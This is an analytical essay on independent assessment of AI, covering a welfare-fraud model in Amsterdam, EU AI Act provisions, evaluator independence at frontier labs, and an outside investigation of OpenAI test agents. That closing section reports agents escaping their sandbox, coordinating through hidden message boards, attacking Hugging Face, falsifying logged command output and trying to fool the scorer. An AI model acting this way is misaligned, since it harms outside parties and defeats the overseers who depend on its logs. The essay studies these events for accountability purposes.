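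Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults in Smart Check, a model for choosing which new welfare applications to investigate. The city used 15 characteristics, left out gender and nationality, and chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to the inputs. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. An early version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than other applicants, so the city reweighted the training cases, which reduced the gap.

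In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications over about three months. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding cases worth investigating. The city ended the project after spending about €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 on consultants. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported this in June 2025, after the city gave them several versions of the model and data on how it had scored real applicants.

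Some of the change in bias may have been chance, because there were so few applications. The change still shows why results from a model's development may not predict its effects in use. An outsider with only the final model could have recomputed scores but not learned whether the people it flagged had done anything wrong. That required the results of the pilot's investigations, which the city held.

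The pilot also produced evidence on whether the model was necessary. If a model finds no more cases worth investigating than the staff already do, the city has little to justify the extra intrusion. Before the pilot, a 15-member council of welfare recipients, advocates and others had advised against the project, but it had no veto and the city went ahead. The council had also questioned whether the city should use such a model at all, which measuring bias can't answer.

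### Routes in European law

The EU's AI Act gives outsiders three rights-related ways to get information about "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in welfare, hiring, policing and education. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed some of its duties. The dates below apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions about public benefits.

| Provision | What it provides | Date |
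|---|---|---|
| Article 27 | Some deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 77 | Authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | A person can ask the deployer to explain a decision | 2 August 2026 |

Article 27 of the EU AI Act covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. They must describe how they will use the system and how often, whom it is likely to affect, what specific harms it could cause, and how humans will oversee it. They must also describe what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. Public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database, most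 of which is open to the public.

The assessment doesn't have to cover whether the deployer needs the system, whether something less intrusive would work, or what the affected people think of it. Amsterdam could have completed such an assessment without mentioning its council's objections. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that a deployer may now refer to or copy parts of its data protection assessment. This avoids duplicate work, but a data protection assessment may contain little about other rights, such as social security.

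A high-risk system already in use before December 2027 generally falls outside the Act's requirements until someone significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A city could therefore keep using an old fraud-detection model for more than three years from now before having to comply.

Article 77 gives bodies such as equality commissions access to documentation that the Act requires, if they need it for their work. Under the amended text, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay and get the documents from the developer or deployer where necessary. These bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask a company directly. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether someone's rights have been violated, they can ask the authority to organise a test of the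 system. This is the most promising of the three routes for an assessor because it can combine records with testing.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can obtain an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The right also covers decisions that a human made based on the system's output. An explanation could help a rejected applicant appeal, but somebody would have to collect and compare many explanations to find a pattern of discrimination across thousands of cases.

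Articles 77 and 86 formally apply already, but they may achieve little before December 2027, when the rules that classify systems as high-risk and require developers to document them take effect. Until then, an equality body may have the power to request a technical file that the developer doesn't yet have to produce. It is also doubtful that a claimant can rely on Article 86 before that date, and no court has settled the question.

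The EU justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were late, and that without them companies would have faced high costs and unclear duties. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* calls the delay the most consequential of the changes. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by digital-rights groups including ECNL, calls the amendment "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply". Assessments rushed through without standards might have been poor, but for the next year people will have fewer ways to find out how these systems treat them.

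### The Framework Convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence would oblige countries under international law to assess the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries would also have to ensure that information about systems that could significantly affect human rights reaches the bodies authorised to see it and, where appropriate, the people affected, so that those people can contest decisions.

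The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 but, contrary to some websites, is not yet in force. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) dates that ratification to 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty still needs at least four more ratifications, including three by member states.

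Even then, countries can choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them. The EU will do so through the AI Act, so the Act's postponed dates will limit what the treaty adds there. HUDERIA can help a country carry out the kind of assessment the treaty requires, but using it doesn't prove compliance.

### Whether self-assessment is more than paperwork

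A deployer that assesses itself has a reason to find few problems. Article 27 lets it fill in a questionnaire and rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the developer. HUDERIA lets the organisation choose the method and decide whether to consult affected people. In 2021 ECNL argued that a regulator or independent expert should oversee such assessments, that affected communities should contribute, and that the results should be public.

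The objection is strong, but a written assessment can still help outsiders. If it names the affected groups, the expected error rate and the person responsible for complaints, outsiders can later check those claims. If the city wrote that payments would continue during investigations and they didn't, a journalist or court could use the document against it. A vague assessment is also somewhat informative, because it shows that the city went ahead without knowing something important. The SyRI judgment suggests that courts can treat such a gap as a reason to rule against a government.

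Self-assessment can stop a system, as it did in Amsterdam. The city compared the model with its caseworkers on real applications and ended the project because the results were poor. One case can't show how often this happens, and any count would miss cities that don't disclose bad results. But it suggests that regulators should require safeguards such as a live comparison with the existing procedure, stopping criteria that the city sets in advance, and enough data for outsiders to check the result.

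Even a willing deployer may struggle to check for discrimination, because it may hold no data on ethnicity or disability. The amended AI Act lets developers and deployers process such data under strict conditions to detect bias, but doesn't require deployers to look for it. One condition is that no other party may access the data, so an outside assessor might have to write the analysis and have the deployer run it. She would then see the totals but have limited ability to check the records behind them.

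### Whether anyone can score a right

Risk managers often rate harms numerically and combine the ratings. Suppose a team rates scale (how grave the harm is) and scope (how many people it affects) from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. Wrongly taking one family's child into care scores 5 × 1 = 5. Making every resident fill in a form twice scores 1 × 5 = 5, though few people would call the two harms equally serious. Multiplying the ratings has no clear meaning because they only rank harms, and a harm rated 5 isn't necessarily five times as bad as one rated 1.

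Weighting the factors in a risk score doesn't solve the problem. ECNL proposed five risk levels and gave an example of a score that counts the intended user three times as heavily as the motive for building the system. Another assessor could defend different weights and get a different ranking. A single total can also hide a violation of one right behind a good result on another.

HUDERIA avoids some of this by letting teams use qualitative methods and suggesting that they consider both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many. ECNL says to treat a risk as higher when nobody can measure it. Otherwise, a developer or deployer could lower its risk score by collecting less data.

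Scores are still useful for deciding what to examine first, when an authority has 200 systems and only enough staff to investigate ten. They are a poor way to decide whether a system is acceptable. Courts give reasons for that decision, and the reasons can include numbers. For example, whether a fraud model wrongly flags 20 people a year or 2,000 matters a great deal to proportionality. But the assessor should report how many people were wrongly flagged and what happened to them, so that others can disagree with her judgement without repeating her work.

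### General-purpose models before their uses are known

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can help a pupil with homework or an official with a deportation case. Its developer can't list everyone it may affect, and no court could judge whether a use is necessary without knowing what the use is.

Assessors can still examine a lot before a model is deployed. Some effects on rights have already happened by then, such as those from using personal data in training or from the treatment of the workers who labelled the data. Assessors can test whether the model reveals private information about real people, performs worse in some languages, or guesses someone's religion from an ordinary message. They can also look at the developer's plans. If the developer is negotiating with police forces or welfare agencies, use of the model by those bodies is foreseeable.

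For other uses, she can reach conditional conclusions. If the model leaves out relevant facts in 8% of summaries of case files written in dialect, an office that relies on those summaries will probably treat some claimants unfairly. The number depends on whether officials also read the original files, which only the office can find out. A good assessment of a general-purpose model would state such conditions clearly enough for a deployer to check them.

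This division of labour works only if the information reaches the deployer. Under the AI Act, a city that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking claimants takes on the developer's duties for the resulting high-risk system. The original developer must then give the city documentation, technical access and information about known limitations. But the amended text exempts a developer that has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the city responsible for assessing a model that the developer has to tell it very little about. Separate EU powers over general-purpose models may help regulators obtain some of that information, but they don't give it to the city or its claimants.

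## What makes an assessor independent of the developer

An assessor who needs a developer's records usually has to negotiate for them, and the developer can attach conditions. Some conditions protect customers' data or the model's weights. Others let the developer influence the findings, often in ways that readers of the report can't detect, so even an honest assessor who accepts them may not be independent.

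### Five tests of independence

Independence depends on who holds five powers over the assessment.

| Power | What a developer could do with it |
|---|---|
| Selecting the assessor | Choose one with a lenient record, or one that lacks the relevant skill |
| Paying | Reward favourable findings with more work |
| Setting the scope | Steer the work away from weak points, or allow too little time |
| Controlling publication | Remove, soften or delay bad findings |
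| Ending the relationship | Withdraw access when the work turns up something unwelcome |

An arrangement can pass four of these tests and still mislead the public. Suppose a regulator picks ten university teams at random to assess a developer's models. A public fund pays them, they decide what to examine, and the developer can't end the work early. But the developer must approve each report before publication. Six teams find little to worry about, four find a serious problem, and the developer blocks three of those four reports. The public sees seven honest reports and will think that one team in seven found a serious problem, when four of the ten did.

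Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto or redact their review for METR. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Readers can therefore have some confidence in this review, but they can't tell whether a harsher one would have been published. The reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could criticise its reasoning but had little chance of noticing what it left out.

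An earlier METR project was more independent on publication but less so on termination. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and other confidential information. None of them could veto the public report, but each could leave silently at any point before it had approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company joined and then left because it disliked METR's findings.

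METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its decision to offer a silent exit and its choice of which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, which seems reasonable. It also tried not to invite safety comparisons between the companies, which is harder to defend because customers and regulators would have found them useful.

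### The Gujarat experiment

The best field evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from pollution control. Gujarat, a state in western India, required many industrial plants to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years.

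They chose about half of the plants at random for the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had three main features:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements soon afterwards (back-checks). In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

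Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while back-checks found that about 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The heaviest polluters made most of the cuts.

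Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment and central payment might have achieved little without back-checks. The regulator already decided what auditors measured and already received their reports, so the experiment also doesn't show what happens when the company under audit can redact the findings.

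The comparison with AI has other limits. Soot has a legal limit and a standard measurement method, so a second engineer can repeat a reading within days. There is no agreed unit for the risk that a developer loses control of a model. To back-check an AI evaluator, a second team would need the same access, and it might disagree for good scientific reasons. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while only a few companies build frontier models and few organisations can assess them. The regulator in Gujarat could also shut down a plant, which gave plants a reason to respond to accurate reports.

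Even so, the experiment gives strong reason to worry about letting a company choose and pay its own assessor. In Gujarat, professional auditors working under a legal duty misreported a quantity that anyone with the right instrument could check. Misreporting would be harder to catch when the finding is a judgement about a model's intentions.

### The offers of September 2026

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like that of its own senior staff. In September 2026, several industry leaders called for such evaluators within a few days of one another. These leaders included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI.

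On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

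Anthropic itself will pay Accenture for this work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said pooled or government money would be better but that neither source existed yet. The arrangement therefore resembles Gujarat's old system, in which the company under audit chose and paid the auditor. Accenture also has a second commercial relationship to protect, because it is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. As a large firm, it could survive the loss of one client more easily than a small evaluator could. It also has a reputation to protect, but Gujarat's auditors had reputations too.

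More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter the same day. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. Frontier companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and don't make any payment depend on the findings.
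2. Companies embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak promptly to the company's board and publish their evidence after a time-limited redaction process. Redactions may protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
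4. Companies don't retaliate over unflattering findings. Evaluators have reasonable protection from lawsuits and funding that would survive such findings.
5. Evaluators get access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties. This includes candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Accenture looks like a poor choice by the first condition. The letter is strongest on payment and publication, and weaker on selection because it lets companies choose their evaluators. A company could also quietly decline to invite a critic back and deny that it was retaliating. Embedding several evaluators reduces both problems, because it would be harder for a company to choose five lenient organisations than one.

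The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the civil-rights campaigner Joy Buolamwini. They also include leaders of evaluation organisations, which would benefit from more demand for their services.

The letter cites AEF-1, a standard that defines terms for credible evaluations, as one way to put such conditions into practice. Its early adopters, METR (for the Frontier Risk Report), SecureBio and Transluce (for an evaluation concerning mental health), are all evaluators. An evaluator can follow a standard's terms on funding disclosure by itself, but terms about access and redaction have little effect until a developer agrees to them.

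### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that in private negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared losing trade secrets, including through evaluators who might take them to a rival.

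The companies and evaluators were discussing two ways to prevent leaks. The first was for company employees to watch the evaluators work. Staff might then be less willing to tell an evaluator about a problem, which is presumably why the open letter asks for one-to-one conversations. The second was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If this applied to whole organisations, each evaluation organisation would depend on a single company for access and could no longer compare it with others.

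Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new ones while those evaluators learned how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

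Anthropic announced an agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment, a workspace and access comparable to an Anthropic employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

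The first results came three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

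METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether any finding depended heavily on it. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing, but they can't check whether METR interpreted the withheld evidence correctly.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. The company refused on 4 December. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic says it fears that publication would help its competitors,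 but this is a much weaker reason to withhold the material from a committee that promises confidentiality than from the public.

Anthropic currently has no veto over METR's work at the company, but it controls much of the evidence. The table compares this arrangement with the two systems in Gujarat.

| Power | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The plant | Random assignment | Anthropic and METR, by agreement |
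| Payment | The plant | A central fund | METR's donors, though Anthropic supplies free use of its models |
| Scope | The regulator | The regulator | METR chooses its methods, within the access Anthropic grants |
| Publication | Report goes to the regulator | Report goes to the regulator | METR, after redactions by Anthropic |
| Ending | The plant can hire someone else next time | The plant has no say | Access is voluntary |

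### Depth of access against independence

Deeper access tends to make an assessor less independent. A researcher who queries a public chatbot can publish without anyone's approval. If she reads a developer's training records, the developer will want a confidentiality agreement and a chance to check her report. It can also punish her by ending access she can't get elsewhere.

The argument for accepting this is that outsiders cannot make some findings. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can watch a model being trained, follow the decisions behind it, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. METR's work provides an example. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company gave a central estimate just below two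 in its private report and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. Someone with only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two or how unsure the company was.

Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI's contribution to its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

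The case for using many outside assessors with less access is that no developer can silence them all, and they can check each other's work. As an invented example, suppose an embedded evaluator has an 80% chance of finding a certain flaw, but the developer keeps half of such findings out of her report. The public then has a 40% chance of learning about the flaw. If ten outside teams each have an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The comparison reverses if the flaw shows up only in internal records, because the outside teams then have no chance of finding it. Teams that all use the same public interface may also miss the same things.

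The open letter's signatories want embedding to complement public transparency and wider access for independent researchers, not replace them. The danger is that companies will adopt only embedding, since admitting six people on negotiated terms is easier for them than opening up to hundreds of critics.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses the further problem of making sure that outsiders' access to company operations produces useful results. Access lets an evaluator investigate, but to produce evidence she also needs a clear question, a sound method and a report detailed enough for others to test her answer. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

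METR had far better access to Anthropic than any outsider has, but it still couldn't settle how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks on the assessment and held about fifteen interviews. On the benchmark index behind the main estimate, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

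In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. She thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove. She argues that investigators should instead gather evidence as scientists do and let readers form their own views. Companies could then learn from each other's safety practices, and scientists elsewhere could help set standards.

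Publishing the evidence would also let outsiders judge the evaluators. If an evaluator gives only a verdict, nobody can tell whether its investigation was careful or just friendly to the developer. Cotra accepts that redactions make perfect transparency impossible. METR's report on Anthropic, published six weeks after her essay, fell well short of her ideal on the evidence that mattered most. Anthropic was responsible for this, not METR, which shows that an evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to be transparent.

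### Whether evaluators are too close to the companies

Some critics say that evaluators can't be independent because they need the companies more than the companies need them. A developer decides whether, when and under what conditions to grant access, and evaluators who list developers as partners have a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of these critics also think evaluations put the burden of proof in the wrong place, because the company carries on until an outsider shows that its model is dangerous.

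*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports a different complaint, about assessors' personal ties. Some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluation groups too close to the leading companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Many people in it regard advanced AI as a grave danger. One of the lead outside investigators of the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

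METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That addresses the charge that he was on the board at the time, but it doesn't settle whether the couple expected the appointment. A more general reply is that few people know how to evaluate frontier models, and most of those who do learned at the companies that build them. Financial regulators hire from banks for the same reason. But hiring from the industry is easier to defend if the evaluator requires cooling-off periods and keeps staff off cases involving their former employers.

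METR has a good case for being financially independent of AI companies. It says that it has never accepted funding from them and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its conflict-of-interest policy requires it to disclose any conflict that it can't remove. It does use a significant amount of free model access from the companies, which is valuable. But it recently raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*, so it could probably pay for much of this access if it had to. However, it couldn't buy access to Anthropic's internal records.

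METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic, a company it depends on, over Anthropic's early warning threshold, which shows that an evaluator with deep access can openly contradict a company. It sometimes leaves a record of how its reviews change, too. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report and an updated one, which took into account changes it expected Anthropic to make. The public disagreement doesn't show how often METR holds back, though, and METR has admitted that it sometimes does. The criticism about dependence therefore seems largely right about voluntary access, but it doesn't establish that METR's published conclusions are wrong.

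On the burden of proof, evaluators can reply that a law requiring proof of safety would need people who can check it, and that evaluation work is developing those skills. This is a reason to have evaluators, but it doesn't justify treating a lack of bad findings as permission to proceed.

A shared outlook is harder to deal with than a financial tie, because disclosing it doesn't remove it. It could distort findings in either direction. Some critics fear that evaluators who worry about catastrophe will exaggerate it, and others that evaluators who know and like a company's staff will trust them too much. An evaluator's outlook also affects which questions it asks. METR studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents, so it wouldn't investigate whether a model treats benefit claimants unfairly even if it were completely independent. Embedding several organisations helps only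 if some of them specialise in other harms, and for now the companies decide which ones to invite.

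## The outside investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

Investigators can't rerun an incident the way an evaluator can rerun a test, so they depend on the records that the developer kept and agrees to share. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. The researchers published the terms they worked under along with their findings, and other outsiders soon uncovered related events, so we can say fairly precisely what the investigation missed.

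### The attack

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string of characters as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept it off the internet and away from other agents. Some tasks appear to have had no solution, because the specified flaw didn't offer a way in. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have not been solved by any model.

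Agents stuck on such tasks found they could leave one another notes in an internal service for downloading software. They reached the internet through the same service and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day and told the public on 21 July.

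### What OpenAI agreed to

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the agreement they reached with OpenAI on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and joined as a METR contractor. The terms were:

- The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits. The original plan allowed for only one visit of two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice.
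- They could address seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one.
- OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July.
- OpenAI paid no fee, but it gave the investigators free use of its models to analyse the evidence. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.
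- The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

The outside investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into OpenAI's systems, or how well OpenAI was investigating. They also didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

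The investigators could query GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, and a version of it with fewer safeguards. They couldn't query the unreleased research model that powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident.

The investigators could read the research model's raw reasoning, which outsiders rarely see, but they couldn't send the model any questions, which even black-box access allows. They therefore couldn't test whether it would attack again under different instructions.

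### The evidence and its gaps

The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the agents' message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves but could ask for more data.

For their first two visits, the outside investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps in this evidence in their second draft, and OpenAI responded by supplying 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. It selected these using a simpler rule designed to find every agent that had used the main message board.

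To check whether their set of transcripts was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. By the rule of three, even if all 100 messages matched, about 3% of the messages on the board, or nearly 2,000, could still have come from agents the investigators never saw. The check is still a good one because it didn't depend on OpenAI's assurance that the set was complete.

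Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because its working environment had restarted and wiped the latest entries. Some agents also communicated through other channels. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained control of systems that may have let them change it. The investigators thought this probably hadn't mattered but couldn't be sure.

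The agents had falsified part of the record. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the output shown for a command wasn't its real output. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment, though a subtler one would have been harder to notice. A developer can therefore hand over everything it has in good faith and still give investigators some false evidence.

The volume of text was a bigger problem. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). A transcript of one million tokens would be roughly 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people reading ten hours a day for six days would have finished three or four transcripts of that length.

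The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data in an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an attempt to insert malicious code into Hugging Face's software but did not make clear that the code was malicious. The investigators spot-checked the work but often had to rely on it.

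Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. Cotra told Axios that the investigators didn't think the model had deceived them but couldn't confirm this. Using another company's model for part of the work would have given them a useful comparison, but it would have required sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor or running an open model on OpenAI's computers.

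### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. This rarely stopped them, although one agent refused. According to Platformer, the investigators' search found only three to six agents that had briefly considered alerting a human.

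The investigation found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained the string, which OpenAI's version didn't do. Most of their later work, including the attack, aimed to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it.

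An AI classifier labeled 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour as interested in the scorer, and 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' records. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, so the numbers alone would be weak evidence. The order of events is better evidence, because agents that could already produce the answers had little reason to break in for them.

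Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to help the others by running experiments that could crash their task, sometimes after other agents had pressed them to volunteer. An outsider without access to the raw reasoning would have seen only the crashes.

### OpenAI's report on the same day

OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day the investigators published theirs. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the investigators' was 91 (Fortune, 2026), but OpenAI's covered a longer period and a wider range of questions.

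| Date | Event described by OpenAI | Could the outsiders investigate it? |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for one another | No, too early |
| 26 May | Staff see agents using a message board and reaching the internet | No, too early |
| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop | The agents' actions, but not OpenAI's response |
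| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken over the software service, fix some weaknesses and resume testing | The agents' actions, but not OpenAI's response |
| 19 July | Agents gain control of part of OpenAI's own systems | No, too late |

Even within the agreed dates, the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. OpenAI told them that switching to a fresh copy of the software service that day had erased the earlier messages. But according to OpenAI's report, staff had preserved the old service's storage the day before, so a copy of those messages may still exist.

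OpenAI also examined how training had contributed. It found that in one training run for the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they weren't supposed to touch, and were sometimes rewarded for it. It also found that the instructions and software used in its products could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The outside investigators couldn't check either finding, though these are among the most important claims in either report because they concern the cause and the remedy.

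The reports differ in places. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think most were looking for information about the scorer. OpenAI also writes that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found falsified output in transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may concern different logs or different runs. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they couldn't ask about the differences.

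The outside report supports OpenAI's account on other points. Both found that agents tampered with records to fool automated scoring, and both found little sign that the agents were trying to fool people. This agreement gives readers who distrust OpenAI more reason to accept that conclusion than OpenAI's word alone would.

### Activity that other outsiders found

Nine days later, a group of researchers called the Nightingale collective reported that agents had used DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers, as a message board. The researchers had found this activity in late August by searching the public internet. According to Willison's timeline, the agents arrived on 24 May, made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June and stopped abruptly on 22 June, returning briefly in July.

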